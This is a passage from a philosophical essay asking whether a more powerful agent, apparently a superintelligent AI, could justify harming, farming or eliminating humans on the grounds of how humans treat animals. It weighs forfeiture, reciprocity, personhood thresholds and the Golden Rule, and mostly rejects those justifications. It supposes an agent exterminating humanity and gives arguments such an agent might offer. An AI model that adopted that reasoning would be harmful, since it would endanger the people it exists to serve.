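Humans at the mercy of a harsh agent would be in much the same position. The one exception Reis-Dennis makes is that the boy has weaker grounds for resenting last year's victim. Humans would likewise have weaker grounds for resenting chickens that had taken over the world. But the harsh agent has never been in a cage. As Thomas Pogge observed in 2007, someone wronged by a person they have never wronged can ask, "What have I ever done to you?"

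Saul Smilansky, in *The Paradox of Moral Complaint* (2006), finds both sides of this question convincing. Thieves seem to have no grounds to complain when someone robs them, but if robbing anyone is wrong, they seem to have the same grounds as everybody else. Shaham (2011), in *Is There a Paradox of Moral Complaint?*, argues that silencing such people can punish them twice. Suppose guards beat a violent criminal who is already serving a just sentence. If nobody will hear his complaint, he suffers a harm beyond the sentence and the beating, and his right not to be beaten loses much of its practical value.

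Asking for mercy is also different from complaining. A complaint appeals to a rule, so it sounds hollow from someone who ignores that rule, but a plea for mercy doesn't need one. A rich miser who loses everything may feel foolish begging from a neighbour he once turned away, yet he can still beg, and the neighbour still has the same reasons to feed him.

### Losing a right through what others do

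The forfeiture version is more dangerous to humans, because it would mean that harming them isn't wrong, as well as that they can't complain about it. Philosophers have mostly discussed forfeiture when writing about criminal punishment. Rosebury, in *The Theory of the Offender's Forfeited Right*, accepts that a violent man can't consistently appeal to the principle that we shouldn't hurt people without good reason. But he adds that "anyone else could appeal to that principle" on the man's behalf, so it doesn't follow that we may hurt him.

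F2 also has ugly consequences if we take it literally. David Boonin objects that a torturer would lose the right not to be tortured. The theory's leading defender, Christopher Wellman, avoids this by saying that wrongdoers lose a right against proportionate punishment, which need not resemble the crime. Dolinko, in *Rights Forfeiture and Punishment*, objects that Wellman assumes wrongdoers lose rights when he needed to explain why they do.

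Even if Wellman is right, his theory protects most of the people the judge would kill. He holds that people lose a right only by culpably violating someone else's right, or trying to. Infants have done neither, nor have adults who take care not to harm animals, so on his theory they keep their rights regardless of what other people eat.

People have occasionally punished whole groups, even groups of animals, for what some members did. In 1379, after three sows killed a swineherd's son in Burgundy, a court condemned two entire herds, treating the other pigs as accomplices. The prior who owned one of the herds appealed to the duke, Philip the Bold, who pardoned every pig except the three sows. A judge that killed all humans for what some of them do would fail to separate the guilty from the rest, as the duke did.

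A defender of forfeiture can answer that humanity is guilty as a group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, critics think that holding groups responsible violates individual responsibility and fairness, while supporters think it can be fair in at least some cases. The easiest cases are groups that can make decisions, such as companies. But humanity has no body that makes decisions for it, and even when a company is guilty, a court can dissolve it without killing employees who had no part in the wrongdoing.

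Another of Wellman's examples bears on the agent's motives. A thug called Butch, who enjoys cutting strangers' throats, kills a woman without knowing that she is a murderer whose crimes were so terrible that she had forfeited her right to life. Wellman can't accept that Butch acts permissibly, and concludes that wrongdoers forfeit only their right not to be punished, not their right not to be harmed for unrelated reasons. So an agent that eliminated humans to make room for its machines couldn't justify this afterwards by citing how humans treat chickens.

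In *The Reciprocity Theory of Rights*, Rodin gives forfeiture a firmer basis by arguing that some of our most important rights arise from reciprocity between moral agents. I have a right not to be killed by you because, and to the extent that, I respect your right not to be killed by me. This explains why an attacker loses protection. But a hen can't respect anyone's rights, so reciprocity doesn't give hens any rights for humans to violate.

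If hens have rights, those rights must rest on something other than reciprocity, such as an interest in not suffering. Rodin accepts that reciprocity doesn't explain every right, and infants' rights also need another basis. But a right based on an interest doesn't obviously disappear when its holder behaves badly, because the holder still has the interest. So reciprocity explains how rights can be lost, but the interests that might give hens rights don't explain why humans would lose theirs.

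### Which principle people act on

P1 fits how people run farms, but few people would endorse it as stated. Most think it is wrong to torment a dog, even though they are much cleverer than any dog. If people act on any principle when they buy meat, it might be one of several, and these have different implications for a stronger agent.

| Principle | What it allows humans to do | What it would allow a stronger agent to do |
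|---|---|---|
| The more intelligent may use the less intelligent | Farm animals however they like | Farm humans however it likes |
| Everyone may favour their own kind | Put humans first | Put its own kind first |
| Persons may use beings that are not persons | Use animals | Use animals, but not most humans |
| Anyone may kill to meet a serious need | Hunt or herd where there is little other food | Very little, if it has few needs |

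According to the first principle, superior intelligence entitles a being to use less intelligent ones. If that is true, humans have no moral objection to a more intelligent agent using them. If it is false, humans lose one common excuse for how they treat animals, and must find a better one or change their behaviour. The second principle, that one may favour one's own kind, is only a little safer for humans. It needn't permit doing whatever one likes to others, but if it justifies humans keeping hens in cages, it could also justify an agent doing the same to humans.

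A person can consistently choose either side of the dilemma. A ruthless person could accept that the strong may do as they like, even to him, and hope never to meet anyone stronger. Under P2, he would then be bound by that principle, but his accepting it wouldn't make it true or bind his children. A slave trader who sincerely agreed that stronger nations could enslave him would still be wrong about slavery.

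The principle version is therefore better as a challenge to humans than as a permission for the judge. It gives people who object to being used a strong reason to look again at how they use animals. Yaure, in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter*, thinks that challenges to a person's standing also prompt conversation or reflection about the wrong in question.

### A threshold of personhood

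The third principle in the table looks like the best solution. Kantians hold that a being that can act for moral reasons has a special status, and that nobody may use it merely as a means. If this status depends on crossing a threshold, a superior agent does not gain a higher status by being far above it. John Rawls compared such a property to being inside a circle, where some points are nearer the centre than others but all are equally inside. A brilliant judge and a slow-witted gardener would both be persons, and neither could use the other merely as a means.

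A superior being might reply that there is a second, higher threshold that humans have not crossed. Robert Nozick raised this possibility in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described three levels of status: beings at the top may not be sacrificed for anybody, those in the middle may be sacrificed only for higher beings, and those at the bottom may be sacrificed for higher beings or for others at their own level. People who put animals at the bottom usually put themselves at the top, but Nozick suggested that humans might belong in the middle. Perhaps the rule against using people applies only to using them for the sake of other people.

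In 2013 the philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible. Stones have no moral status, mice have some and people have more, and it would be a strange coincidence if the highest possible status belonged to the people who made the ranking. Humans might be unable to understand the capacity that gave these beings their higher status, just as mice can't understand promises.

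This is a serious objection, because nobody can show that a capacity they can't imagine doesn't exist. But the agent can't create a new threshold by announcing one, any more than humans can. It would need a capacity that mattered morally in a way that moral agency doesn't. Humans, unlike mice, can also ask the agent to justify what it is doing and can judge the answer. If that ability is what protects a person, having more of it needn't bring more protection, just as reading faster doesn't entitle anyone to an extra vote. I think this makes it reasonable to believe in the threshold, though it falls well short of proof.

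In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks how far people would accept a moral truth that went against them, for example if the right thing to do were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of a particular kind of lizard. Many people would refuse out of the loyalty to humans that Bernard Williams defended, but someone who championed the lizards wouldn't share that loyalty.

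The threshold has two problems. First, it leaves out infants, as Korsgaard's argument seemed to, and protecting them because they can suffer would also bring in many animals. Second, beings below the threshold can still matter morally. Someone could hold that it is sometimes permissible to kill a pig for food and still think it wrong to keep her in a crate to save a few pence on bacon. So a threshold can explain why it would be wrong for a superior agent to farm humans, but it doesn't excuse the way humans farm pigs.

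### If the judge destroys the weak

Suppose the judge condemns humans because they destroy weaker beings for their own purposes. Humans are weaker than the judge, so if it destroys them, it seems to do what it condemned.

The judge can reply that punishment and rescue are different from the crimes they respond to. A prison officer locks people up without being a kidnapper. Kant made a similar point against the popular form of the Golden Rule, which tells us not to do to others what we don't want done to ourselves. He noted that a criminal could use it against the judge who sentences him, since no judge wants to go to prison. If the difference in guilt between them is a good reply to the criminal, then likeness between two acts doesn't make them equally wrong.

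But the reply works only where the difference is real. Punishment has to fall on the guilty, and rescue has to use the gentlest means that will work. For so powerful an agent, that would hardly ever be extermination. *Collective Guilt*, a modern dialogue in the manner of Plato, shows how quickly punishing a whole people goes wrong. Pericles hates the Persians because their army burned his mother, his sister and his baby niece. Socrates gets him to admit that if the Greeks had attacked first, his own reasoning would mean that burning the baby was not evil. Pericles decides that killing innocent children is wrong, whoever attacked first.

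A judge that killed human babies to avenge calves would be open to the same objection. If its standard is that whoever destroys the innocent may be destroyed, a stronger judge could destroy it on the same grounds. Rosebury makes a related objection to the idea that punishment restores the universality of rights after a crime, since taking away the offender's rights leaves one more person without them.

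A hypocritical judge would have no standing to blame humans, but its complaint about the chickens could still be true, just as Jeff was right that Kate had cheated.

Some judges would also avoid the contradiction. One that only wanted the Earth's materials wouldn't have condemned anybody, so it couldn't be a hypocrite. One that cared only about total welfare could say that it objected to destroying the weak only when the benefit was too small, and that saving trillions of animals was benefit enough. Its critics would have to dispute that calculation, or the idea that such a calculation can settle the matter.

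### The Golden Rule between unequals

The Roman philosopher Seneca advised slave owners to treat their inferiors as they would want a superior to treat them. This turns the asymmetry objection into advice for anyone who has power over others, including both the master and anyone stronger than the master.

Following the Golden Rule is prudent among equals, because neighbours can return a favour or an insult, but a hen can do neither. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but would not, strictly speaking, be bound by justice towards them. He thought humans were plainly in this position with regard to animals.

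Humans would be like Hume's weak creatures next to a sufficiently powerful agent. If Hume was right, they could hope for its kindness but not claim justice from it. Many philosophers reject this view because it implies that people lose their claim to justice once others become strong enough to ignore them. It also implies that a disabled child who could never return a favour or retaliate has no such claim.

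Role reversal offers a basis for following the Golden Rule even toward those who can't retaliate. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. He meant this for persons, but in the 1990s Mark Rowlands extended it so that the choosers don't know their species either. He argued that nobody earns being human, just as nobody earns being born rich. A chooser who might turn out to be a hen would hardly allow battery cages. But the same chooser might also be a human child, and so wouldn't let a superior agent eliminate humanity, at least if the agent could close the farms instead.

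Such a reversal requires us to imagine having the other creature's wants as well as its body. A hen enjoys a dust bath, for example, though I wouldn't. This becomes very difficult when the two minds are very different. Conitzer illustrates the difficulty with seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants would want in the ants' own terms. In one, the humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they breed them in enormous farms, then release them beside the anthills so they can spear them. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light.

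Conitzer asks whether humans could give useful instructions to a superintelligence, but the memoirs also help show what humans could fairly ask of it. Few readers would agree to spend their lives guarding ants, so by the Golden Rule they can't expect a superior agent to spend its existence guarding them. But they might well agree not to pour boiling water on a nest they could walk around. The kindness argument requires roughly this kind of restraint, and a person can know that boiling water harms ants even if the ants don't understand astronomy.

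None of this compels an agent that doesn't care about fairness. A sadist could even use what they learn about a victim's suffering through role reversal.

### Whether kinder humans would be safer

Treating animals better would make no difference to an agent that was interested only in energy or raw materials, because human bodies would still contain the same materials. It would matter more to an agent that was rational in the thick sense, because humans would be doing less harm and the agent would have less reason to interfere with them at all. But such an agent should know not to kill human children even if humans did not treat animals better.

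Reform would help most with an agent that had something like a human sense of fairness and was less willing to help those who had been cruel. In the Gospel of Matthew, a king forgives a servant an enormous debt, then hands him over to the jailers when he refuses to forgive a fellow servant a small one. A king like that would have left the first debt forgiven if the servant had been merciful. An agent that had learned how to treat the weak by watching people might also learn to treat them better if people set a better example.

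Philosophers disagree about how quickly humans could recover their standing to complain. Fritz and Miller describe a woman who once made a rude remark, excused herself for it, and later became considerate. On their view, she is no longer a hypocrite, because she would now blame herself for such a remark, even if she has forgotten making it. People could then regain their standing as soon as they sincerely changed. Reis-Dennis thinks that a change of heart isn't always enough. A former bully who wants to be righteously indignant may also need time to pass, and some ritual, such as an apology, that humbles him and raises the people he hurt. Pigs can't accept an apology, so humans would have to make amends in other ways, such as paying for sanctuaries and giving back some of the land.

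A perceptive agent might be unimpressed by people who freed caged hens only because they expected to be judged. But the hens would still benefit, and that gives people a reason to free them whether or not an agent ever judges humanity.
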